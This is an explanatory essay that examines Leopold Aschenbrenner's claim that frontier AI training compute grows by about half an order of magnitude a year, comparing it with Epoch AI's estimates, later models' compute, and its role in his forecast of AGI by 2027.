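# The claim that frontier AI training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year

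## What Aschenbrenner claimed, and what the numbers mean

Developers train an AI model by showing it data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Nearly all of this work is multiplications and additions. Researchers call each one a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for one model is its training compute. More compute has generally produced more capable models, so people who forecast AI progress track how fast training compute grows among the largest models of the day.

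Leopold Aschenbrenner made one widely discussed estimate of that growth. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to get AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent, until the company fired him in April 2024, according to course slides from Rose-Hulman titled *Situational Awareness* (2024). Two months later he published *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a book-length essay arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, is "strikingly plausible" by 2027. His argument rests partly on the claim that the compute used to train leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, and half of one is the square root of ten, or about 3.16. He says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of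 the field and "SF-gossip", the talk of San Francisco's AI scene. His figures for past compute come from public estimates.

### The claim and its source

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that the training compute of frontier AI systems "has grown at roughly ~0.5 OOMs/year" over the past decade and a half. He attributes this mainly to companies becoming willing to spend far more on a single model, and also to chipmakers specializing their products for AI. He gives little credit to Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in computer chips, which he says delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade even in its heyday. He expects the growth in training compute to continue, calling another 2 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 "very likely" by the end of 2027 and something closer to 3 plausible.

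He illustrates the growth with three language models from OpenAI:

| Model | Training compute | Growth over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 3 × 10²³ FLOP | about 2 OOMs |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 1.5 to 2 OOMs |

Aschenbrenner credits these estimates to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, which he calls widely respected. His link for the table leads to Epoch's database of models, which is also the source of the graph he prints beside the 0.5 figure. He does not explain how he got from the data to 0.5, and he does not define "frontier", which Epoch uses for models among the ten largest by training compute at release. One possible precedent is *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), whose lead author went on to direct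 Epoch. The paper estimated recent growth at 0.6 OOMs a year for ordinary models and 0.4 for the very largest. Half an OOM is between the two, but Aschenbrenner doesn't cite the paper in this passage and may just have rounded.

Aschenbrenner writes that GPT-4 used roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, but the low end of his table gives 2,000. He presumably added the rounded entries in the last column, 2 and 1.5, to get 3.5 OOMs, a factor of about 3,200. Epoch AI now lists GPT-2 at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half the figure in his essay.

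### How to calculate training compute

Developers often do not report training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. They use one of two standard methods, depending on what the developer has disclosed.

If the size of the model and the amount of training data are public, one can count the operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments into which developers cut text before training. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so this "forward pass" takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Reducing the model's error then requires a "backward pass", which computes how that error depends on each parameter and on the inputs to each layer. Each of those two calculations takes about as much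 compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter and brings the total to 6.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. So its training compute was about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. That matches Aschenbrenner's table. The formula assumes that every token passes through the whole model once. If the developer trained on the data several times, the result must be multiplied by the number of passes. Some newer models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of the network for each token, so only their active parameters count.

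The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed here is the manufacturer's figure for operations per second (FLOP/s). Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the institute's guide to filling gaps in its database, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50%. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually involves guessing the utilisation.

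The guide's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, equivalent to running 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Epoch assumes OpenAI used. Multiplying the 2,500 V100-days by the 86,400 seconds in a day, the peak speed and a utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

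GPT-4's training compute is harder to estimate because OpenAI has published neither the model's size nor the hardware used. Aschenbrenner cites analysts who think OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and elsewhere in the essay he supposes that training took three months. An A100 peaks at about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 30 to 50% utilisation, those assumptions give between 1.7 and 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which falls within his range and includes Epoch AI's current estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵. The agreement offers only limited support, because Epoch's estimate also relies on secondhand reports about the chips and the training time. Epoch grades it "speculative", a label for estimates that could be off by a factor of about 31 in either direction, which is 1.5 OOMs, or three years of growth at Aschenbrenner's rate.

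### What half an order of magnitude amounts to

Writers on this subject switch between OOMs, multiples and doubling times. The table converts Aschenbrenner's rate and two others that come up often.

| Growth per year | In OOMs per year | Doubling time | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16x | 0.50 | 7.2 months | 100x |
| 4x | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 256x |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 625x |

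OOMs are practical because they can be added, while multiples have to be multiplied. Two years at 0.5 OOMs a year make 1 OOM. OOMs also make growth rates easier to compare. In the interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla, Epoch's director, told Filan that training compute was growing about 4x a year while chip efficiency improved by 35%. Filan asked whether compute was therefore growing twelve times as fast, which is roughly 4 divided by 0.35. Sevilla suggested comparing OOMs instead, roughly 0.6 against 0.12, which makes compute growth about five times as fast.

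Aschenbrenner describes the growth of compute as "close to 5x the speed of Moore's law". Half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year is 5 OOMs a decade, which is five times the low end of his range for Moore's law, 1 OOM a decade. It is only a little over three times the high end, 1.5 OOMs a decade, which corresponds to the more familiar version of the law, a doubling every two years.

The 4x and 5x rows mark the range that Epoch AI recommended in May 2024, a month before the essay came out. Aschenbrenner's round number is therefore lower, and so more cautious, than the growth rate Epoch found in its own data. The gap looks small over one year, but after four years Epoch's range puts training compute 2.6 to 6.3 times as high as his does.

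The three GPT models in his table imply even faster growth. GPT-2 and GPT-4 were released about four years apart, and his table shows compute rising by 3.3 to 4 OOMs between them, or 0.8 to 1 OOM a year. If compute had grown by only 0.5 OOMs a year from GPT-2 onwards, GPT-4 would have used about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 2023, hardly more than GPT-3 used in 2020.

Aschenbrenner addresses this by calling the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 "an unusual overhang". GPT-2 was a small experiment by the standards of the hardware then available, so OpenAI could scale up quickly by moving to an entire data center. GPT-3 used up that slack, and the next model required a new and much bigger cluster.

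The dates in Epoch's database largely support his claim. GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2 and used 75 times as much compute, a rate of about 1.5 OOMs a year. GPT-4 followed 34 months later, and his range for its compute implies growth of between 0.5 and 0.76 OOMs a year. His rate therefore fits the later step only at the bottom of that range. Epoch's current figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4 imply 0.65 OOMs, or about 4.5x, a year. This is a weak test, because with three models the result depends mostly on which one you start from.

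### Training runs, clusters and the world's chips

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a later chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the same growth rate for training compute, half an order of magnitude a year, to project the size of the largest training clusters, which are sets of chips linked together to work on one job. He measures clusters in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The 25,000 A100s behind GPT-4 count as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because an H100 is two to three times as fast as an A100. Starting from that figure in 2022, he multiplies by ten every two years, which gives 100,000 in 2024, a million in 2026 and 100 million in 2030.

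Aschenbrenner still uses the figure 0.5, but now for chips instead of operations. He switches between the two without saying so. Even in the first chapter, he describes 2 more OOMs of compute as a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars.

This is harmless if training runs and clusters grow at the same rate. In the hardware formula, a run's compute depends on the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation and the run's duration, so the two rates match if utilisation and duration stay constant and each run uses the whole of the largest cluster. In practice the rates have differed. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that training runs have been getting longer by about 1.4x a year, and that developers trained some of the largest models, among them GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, across more than one cluster.

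Longer training runs could reconcile Aschenbrenner's rate with Epoch's. If the computing power of the largest cluster grows 3.16x a year and runs get 1.4x longer each year, training compute grows 4.4x a year, near the middle of Epoch's range. Aschenbrenner doesn't argue this, and he states the 0.5 for training compute first. Still, his rate could turn out too low for training runs and about right for clusters.

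A big cluster also doesn't prove that anyone has done a big training run. The largest publicly known run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known AI data center, which Amazon operates for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 30 to 50% utilisation, it could repeat the Grok 4 run in 17 to 28 days. But the number of chips doesn't show whether anyone uses the site for a single run of several months.

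The world's total stock of AI chips is a third quantity. Aschenbrenner guesses that overall spending on AI compute doubles each year while the largest clusters grow about 3x. If so, the largest cluster must take up a rising share of the chips shipped each year, and he projects that this share will grow from 1 or 2% in 2024 to about 10% in 2028. He thinks this could happen because fewer companies will keep competing. Most chips would still do other work, mainly running finished models for users. He gives the example of Meta, which had bought 350,000 H100s but had only about 45,000 in its largest training clusters.

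## How the growth is measured, and whether it has held

### How Epoch builds its series

Epoch AI keeps records of more than 3,200 AI systems, the oldest from 1950, and estimates growth rates from selected groups of them. A model counts as notable if it set a new best result on a recognized benchmark, was described in a paper with more than 1,000 citations, has historical importance, or is widely used. A model counts as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, regardless of how well it performs.

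When a developer hasn't published a model's training compute, Epoch's staff estimate it by one of the two standard methods, often from little information. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* mentions developers who disclose only "months" of training or "trillions" of data points, and some estimates draw on leaks or benchmark scores. Epoch expects a record labeled "confident" to be within a factor of 3 of the truth and one labeled "likely" to be within a factor of 10. It labels its GPT-4 record "speculative", the least certain label.

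The compute figure for each model covers two stages: pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and post-training, which teaches it to reason through problems and respond usefully. Epoch AI adds the two together, according to a joint article by writers from Epoch and Google DeepMind. It leaves out supporting work, such as using another model to generate synthetic training data. For the model phi-4, an extreme case, that work accounted for about 25% of the pre-training budget.

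To get a growth rate, Epoch takes the logarithm of each model's compute and fits a straight line through the values, ordered by release date:

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × (release date in years)

The slope b is the growth in OOMs a year, and 10ᵇ is the yearly multiple. Epoch uses the bootstrap to see how much the slope depends on which models are in the data. It draws a random sample of the models, in which some appear more than once and others not at all, fits the line again, and repeats this 1,000 times. A 90% interval contains the middle 90% of the slopes.

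The bootstrap can't reveal an error that all the estimates share. A constant error shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows over time distorts the slope. If Epoch's estimates had been accurate in 2020 and had drifted to three times too high by 2026, a measured growth rate of 5x a year would correspond to a true rate of about 4.2x.

### The 2024 estimates

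By May 2024, Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in its 2022 paper. These were its main results:

| Group | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | In OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x | 0.61 |
| Ten largest models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x | 0.72 |
| Ten largest models, after a slowdown | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x | 0.62 |
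| Ten largest language models, after a slowdown | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x | 0.70 |

Aschenbrenner's figure of 3.16x a year is below the first three intervals and barely inside the fourth, which Epoch calls a 90% interval in its text and an 80% interval in its summary table.

Two of the rows describe growth after a slowdown. Epoch's tentative explanation for the slowdown among the ten largest models of any kind resembles what Aschenbrenner says about GPT-2 and GPT-3. Before 2018, researchers ran small experiments on hardware that could have supported much bigger ones, so they could scale up quickly. Beyond roughly 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Language models followed a similar pattern a little later. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but much of that was catching up from a low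 base, and growth for the largest ones slowed around the time of GPT-3.

The estimated growth rate after 2018 depends on two choices. One is whether to include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing systems. They used so much training compute, most of it to simulate games, that including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Epoch leaves them out of its preferred estimate. The other choice is whether to model the slowdown as only a change in the trend line's slope, or to let the line also jump to a different level.

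| Fit to the ten largest models | Date of the change | Growth afterwards | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend, without AlphaGo | January 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Break, without AlphaGo | August 2018 | 4.8x | 3.8x to 6.0x |
| Bend, with AlphaGo | January 2018 | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x |
| Break, with AlphaGo | June 2018 | 4.4x | 3.7x to 5.3x |

The third row is 0.52 OOMs a year, almost exactly Aschenbrenner's figure, but it isn't the most natural reading of the data. It requires including two game-playing systems in a trend that people mostly use to think about language models, and with those systems included, the broken line fits better by the statistical score in Epoch's appendix. In the preferred fit, the date of the change could also be anywhere from October 2016 to August 2019.

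The definition of a frontier model also affects the result. In 2022 Epoch selected models that were unusually large compared with others released around the same time. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives growth of 3.7x a year since 2010, while the running top ten gives 5.3x. The latter result stays between 5.2x and 5.4x whether the list has five models or twenty.

Epoch AI's more recent summary estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. That interval is much narrower than the 2024 one and excludes Aschenbrenner's rate.

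### Projecting forward from GPT-4

Epoch AI checked its rates by projecting forward from GPT-3. Growth of 4x to 5x a year would give 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch's estimates for the two models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. Projections at Aschenbrenner's rate would have been too low by a factor of about 2.6 both times. But Epoch had calculated its rates from data that included both models, so the good fit is not very surprising.

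Models released after May 2024 make a fairer test. Starting from GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the three rates give:

| Date | 0.5 OOMs a year | 4x a year | 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 5.1 × 10²⁶ | 8.5 × 10²⁶ |
| December 2026 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 8.4 × 10²⁷ |

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. The estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from Epoch AI is almost exactly on the 4x line and 1.7 times as high as Aschenbrenner's rate predicts. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the largest known run therefore grew by about 0.6 OOMs a year.

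The estimates are too rough to distinguish growth of 0.5 OOMs a year from 0.6. If GPT-4 used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the top of the range in Aschenbrenner's own table, growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was 0.47 OOMs a year, slightly below his 0.5. Still, the claim did reasonably well in its first year. A prediction of the largest training run of mid-2025, made in June 2024 using his rate, would have been off by less than a factor of two.

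Later growth is much harder to measure. In the second half of 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. If nobody had done a larger one by December 2026, growth since GPT-4 would be only 2.4x a year, or 0.37 OOMs. But a company may well have done a larger run that nobody outside it could estimate.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

Some of the best models had already fallen below the trend by the time Grok 4 came out. Each whole-numbered GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it released earlier in 2025.

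Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they learned to train models to reason at length before answering, and extra compute for this training improved the models far more than the same amount of additional pre-training. Epoch estimates that a developer could cut pre-training by a factor of about ten without losing performance. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train now needs only $20 million of pre-training. The factor of ten comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

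On a test of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% and its reasoning model o1 scored 77% at its high setting. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind think that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Part of the improvement came from o1 using more compute to answer each question.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the same reasoning training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. This training takes many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, and each experiment is slower and more expensive with a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released that.

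Big models are also expensive to serve. GPT-4.5 cost customers 15 times as much as GPT-4o per token sent and 10 times as much per token received, according to *GPT 4.5*, a set of technical notes on the model. Epoch thinks this may be another reason OpenAI kept GPT-5 small, but isn't sure how much it mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then a cheaper one to imitate it.

GPT-5 was one of several such cases. Epoch found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 did. Their compute therefore grew by at most 1.6x a year, while that of the largest runs grew by about 5x. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used well over three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform the best models from competing labs.

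In September 2025 Epoch expected that the best models would again come from the largest training runs. Developers were increasing the compute used for reasoning training about tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1% of the pre-training budget to 100% in eight months, and further increases would then substantially raise total training compute. Epoch concluded that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released models under the GPT-6 name but has not published the training compute figures needed to check this prediction.

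### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

The most direct evidence on the models of 2026 comes from Anthropic, and it suggests that growth has not returned to trend. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that outsiders often overestimate the compute behind its models and that many used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The LessWrong user backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training.

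A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has five times the compute of GPT-4. Over the 45 months from March 2023 to December 2026, that is growth of about 1.5x a year, close to what Epoch's threshold implied for the state-of-the-art models of 2023 to 2025. At Aschenbrenner's rate, a model in December 2026 would have 15 times the compute of the 10²⁶ FLOP model, and at 5x a year it would have 84 times as much.

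Some outside figures had been far higher. Four days before Kaplan's article, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks and Anthropic both had a stake in the number. Sacks was arguing against a proposal to regulate models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold Anthropic has supported since June 2026. The company's case is stronger if leading models fall below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in existing state laws. That is a reason to read Anthropic's wording carefully, though a false statement about its own training runs would be risky for a company about to let in outside evaluators.

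The wording leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" Claude models could be below 10²⁶ while the largest, Mythos and Fable, are above it. He guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable, which would still be less compute than Grok 4 used. He guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the bigger model that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. Aschenbrenner's rate predicts that figure for December 2026, but Anthropic will only start pre-training in January, so the finished model would arrive somewhat later than the rate predicts. These are one commenter's guesses, and he had just lowered his earlier ones because of the disclosure.

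His revisions also switch number formats, which complicates counting FLOP. He had expected 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the postponed run in 8-bit arithmetic, while his new figure is for 16-bit. Chips do the less precise 8-bit operations faster, by a factor of 4.4 on Nvidia's Rubin generation, according to Nesov. On those chips the two runs would take about the same time, even though the 8-bit run has four times as many operations. A change of number format can therefore look like a change in the growth of compute.

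Other companies have said even less. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, an Our World in Data article, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) point out that most values in the standard chart of training compute are Epoch's indirect estimates, which can be off by a factor of 30 or more, and that nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into the latest leading models. They want the companies to publish these figures, which the companies already have. Until that happens, recent trend lines can include only the models whose compute someone has managed to estimate, and those may not be the largest.

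Another kind of evidence is the pre-training loss OpenAI has published for its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Much larger training runs could produce such a drop, but so could better data or training methods, and Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability. The loss curve alone can't show whether OpenAI resumed scaling up compute.

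### Where the rest of the compute goes

A company can use far more compute than the year before without training a larger model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while the company moved from GPT-4.5 to the smaller GPT-5. Final training runs are a small part of such a budget. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. The rest had to cover both the final runs and answering users.

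Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind reasoning models, uses compute that is only partly included in a model's total. Developers train separate "reward models" to grade the answers, and Epoch's count leaves those out. They also train small models to imitate large ones, which is called distillation, and the large model's compute doesn't count towards the small one's total. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from Behemoth, and Nesov suspects that Anthropic similarly distilled one of its Opus models from Mythos. If so, a Claude model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP of counted training compute may get part of its ability from a much larger run.

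Whether Aschenbrenner's claim has held depends largely on what "frontier" means. If it means the largest models, as in Epoch's data, the claim was roughly right through mid-2025, though slightly low, and nobody can check it properly after that. If it means the most capable models, compute for many of them has grown much more slowly since GPT-4 than he claimed. The distinction hardly mattered when he wrote, because the largest model was usually also among the best.

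Epoch AI and Anthropic's Kaplan disagree about whether training runs will again grow as fast as data centers. Epoch noted in 2025 that companies were still building data centers though their training runs were growing more slowly, which leaves room for a sudden jump in run size. Kaplan, according to 机器之心, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any run larger than 10²⁶ FLOP, even with no limits on its research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much.

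## How counting orders of magnitude becomes a forecast of AGI

Training compute is one of three inputs to Aschenbrenner's forecast. In Situational Awareness, he adds up the progress he expects from all three by the end of 2027 and compares it with the progress between GPT-2 and GPT-4. So if training compute grows more slowly than he assumed, his prediction could still come true, provided the other two make up the difference.

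### The arithmetic of the forecast

The second input is algorithmic efficiency. If a better method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute, Aschenbrenner treats it as equivalent to ten times more compute used the old way. Multiplying physical compute by this gain gives effective compute. In OOMs, the two add:

growth in effective compute = growth in physical compute + gain in efficiency

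He puts efficiency gains at about 0.5 OOMs a year too. His best evidence comes from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, where the compute needed for a given performance fell at that rate from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. For recent years he relies partly on prices, because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI charged about as much for GPT-4 at release as it had for GPT-3, though GPT-4 was far better. But he acknowledges that prices reflect the cost of running a model, which can fall without any improvement in training.

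The third input, unhobbling, has no number in his sum:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | base model to chatbot | chatbot to agent |

In the final step, Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. He argues that another jump of that size could produce a model as capable as a PhD or other expert, and that unhobbling would let it work alone for weeks. Such a model could do an AI researcher's job.

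His own rates give slightly less than his best guess. At 0.5 OOMs a year from physical compute and 0.5 from efficiency, four years add 4 OOMs, which is less than the smallest estimate of the earlier jump. Most of the gap disappears if the period is counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, which is 4.75 years and gives 4.75 OOMs. Physical compute supplied between two thirds and four fifths of the earlier jump but would supply only half of the next one at his rates, so the forecast depends more on efficiency, which is harder to measure.

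### Putting in newer estimates

Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers have since made a higher estimate of efficiency gains. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the training recipe. The two were separated by estimating k within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. On average, k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement with an unchanged recipe, a developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times, as much compute each year, an increase of 0.78 OOMs.

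The table applies both efficiency estimates to the 4.75 years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027.

| Physical compute per year | Efficiency per year | Total by the end of 2027 | Share from physical compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs | 4.8 OOMs | 50% |
| 0.5 OOMs | 0.78 OOMs | 6.1 OOMs | 39% |
| 4x | 0.78 OOMs | 6.6 OOMs | 44% |
| 5x | 0.78 OOMs | 7.0 OOMs | 47% |
| 1.5x | 0.78 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs | 18% |
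| No growth | 0.78 OOMs | 3.7 OOMs | 0% |

Anthropic's disclosure implies growth of roughly 1.5x a year for a model at 10²⁶ FLOP. Even at that rate, effective compute would just reach the low end of the GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump. With no growth, the total would still be within Aschenbrenner's range of 3 to 6 OOMs, but short of a full jump.

These totals make the forecast look stronger than it is if efficiency was already improving 6x a year before GPT-4. In that case, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was larger, at 6.7 to 7.2 OOMs, and only growth of 5x a year in physical compute would match it by the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner has a reason to count smaller efficiency gains for those years, since GPT-3 was mostly a bigger GPT-2, with few new methods.

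The estimate of 6x is also very uncertain. The three Llama families give central values of 4x, 5x and 20x, and the full range runs from 1x, meaning no improvement, to 50x. Over 4.75 years, that range amounts to 0 to 8 OOMs, a much wider spread than the one between the rows of the table.

The same model gives a rough estimate of how much a compute slowdown would delay progress. The capability of the best models has risen by about 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that it would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stopped growing. Progress that would otherwise take three years would then take about five and a half. Across their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, it would take between 3.3 and 16.5 years. This assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate after compute stops growing.

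### What an order of magnitude buys

Aschenbrenner's inference works only if an OOM of effective compute adds about as much capability after GPT-4 as before. Results from Ho and colleagues give this some support. Within a model family, they found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, by 0.39 units per OOM. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on their scale and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scores 2.65. The difference equals 2.7 OOMs, or 1.1 OOMs a year, close to Aschenbrenner's rate of 1. But that difference includes gains from reasoning training, which he would count as unhobbling.

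A steady rise on a benchmark scale doesn't show what jobs a model can do. Ho and colleagues therefore link their scale to "time horizons", meaning how long a person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. By their formula, each OOM makes the time horizon about 4.2 times as long. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes, and five more OOMs would extend it to about 80 hours, or two working weeks. That would be an enormous improvement, but a research project can take months, and nobody knows whether the formula holds that far out.

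The comparison with schoolchildren is weaker. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article in the US publication Lawfare, points out that high schoolers can drive and can be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief. GPT-4 could not drive or be trusted not to invent cases, though it beat most high schoolers on exams. Putting people and models on one scale hides such differences. Aschenbrenner uses the comparison but calls it "difficult and flawed".

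Kannegieter also argued that language models can't reason, a claim that later models have undermined. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 the next month, and every model that advanced the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Kannegieter's claim that scale alone would not be enough is better supported, because the improvement came from a new training method.

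Aschenbrenner and Kannegieter also disagree about data. Llama 3 had already used over 15 trillion tokens, about half of what remains of a large public crawl of the internet after simple removal of duplicates. Repeating data helps only up to a point. Aschenbrenner concedes "a very real chance things stall out", but expects companies to find a way around the shortage. Kannegieter calls this faith in researchers rather than a solution. Reasoning training has since let developers use more compute without more internet text, though it works best where a computer can check the answers.

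### Whether unhobbling can be counted

Aschenbrenner expresses the gains from several examples of unhobbling as equivalent increases in compute. Human raters liked a small model trained on human feedback as much as one over 100 times larger without that training. On math problems, letting a model reason step by step helped more than a tenfold increase in compute. A survey by Epoch AI found that techniques such as tools and agent software typically improved results on many benchmarks as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in compute would.

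Adding these figures up makes little sense, because each applies to a particular test, and one of them measures how much people like the answers. Aschenbrenner admits that unhobbling is hard to put on the same scale as the other inputs, but judges it roughly as important.

His boldest estimate comes from the board game Hex, where 1.2 OOMs more compute during play can replace 1 OOM of training compute. If a language model could think about a problem for months instead of minutes, using 10,000 times as many tokens, he suggests the gain might equal 3 OOMs of training compute. But research lacks the fixed rules and clear winner that Hex has.

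A critic writing for an effective altruism audience called the OOM a made-up unit, because Aschenbrenner uses it for operations, for algorithms and sometimes for ability. The critic also objected to the word "hobbled", because whenever GPT-4 fails at something a high schooler can do, one can say that it has the ability but can't use it yet. The complaint about units goes too far, since operations can be counted and efficiency is defined as the compute saved at equal performance. But the critic is right about unhobbling, and the forecast depends on it, because Aschenbrenner expects a drop-in coworker and not just a better chatbot.

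He predicted the direction correctly. In June 2024 he wrote that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their own errors, and within months o1 made large gains that way. Ho and colleagues' capability scores already include such gains, so adding unhobbling separately to the totals above would count some of those gains twice.

### Whether efficiency depends on compute

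Some new methods help mainly in large training runs, so the two trends may not be independent, although adding them suggests that one could stop while the other carried on. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts might save 10% of training compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Part of the apparent gain from better algorithms would then come from more compute, and would shrink if compute stopped growing.

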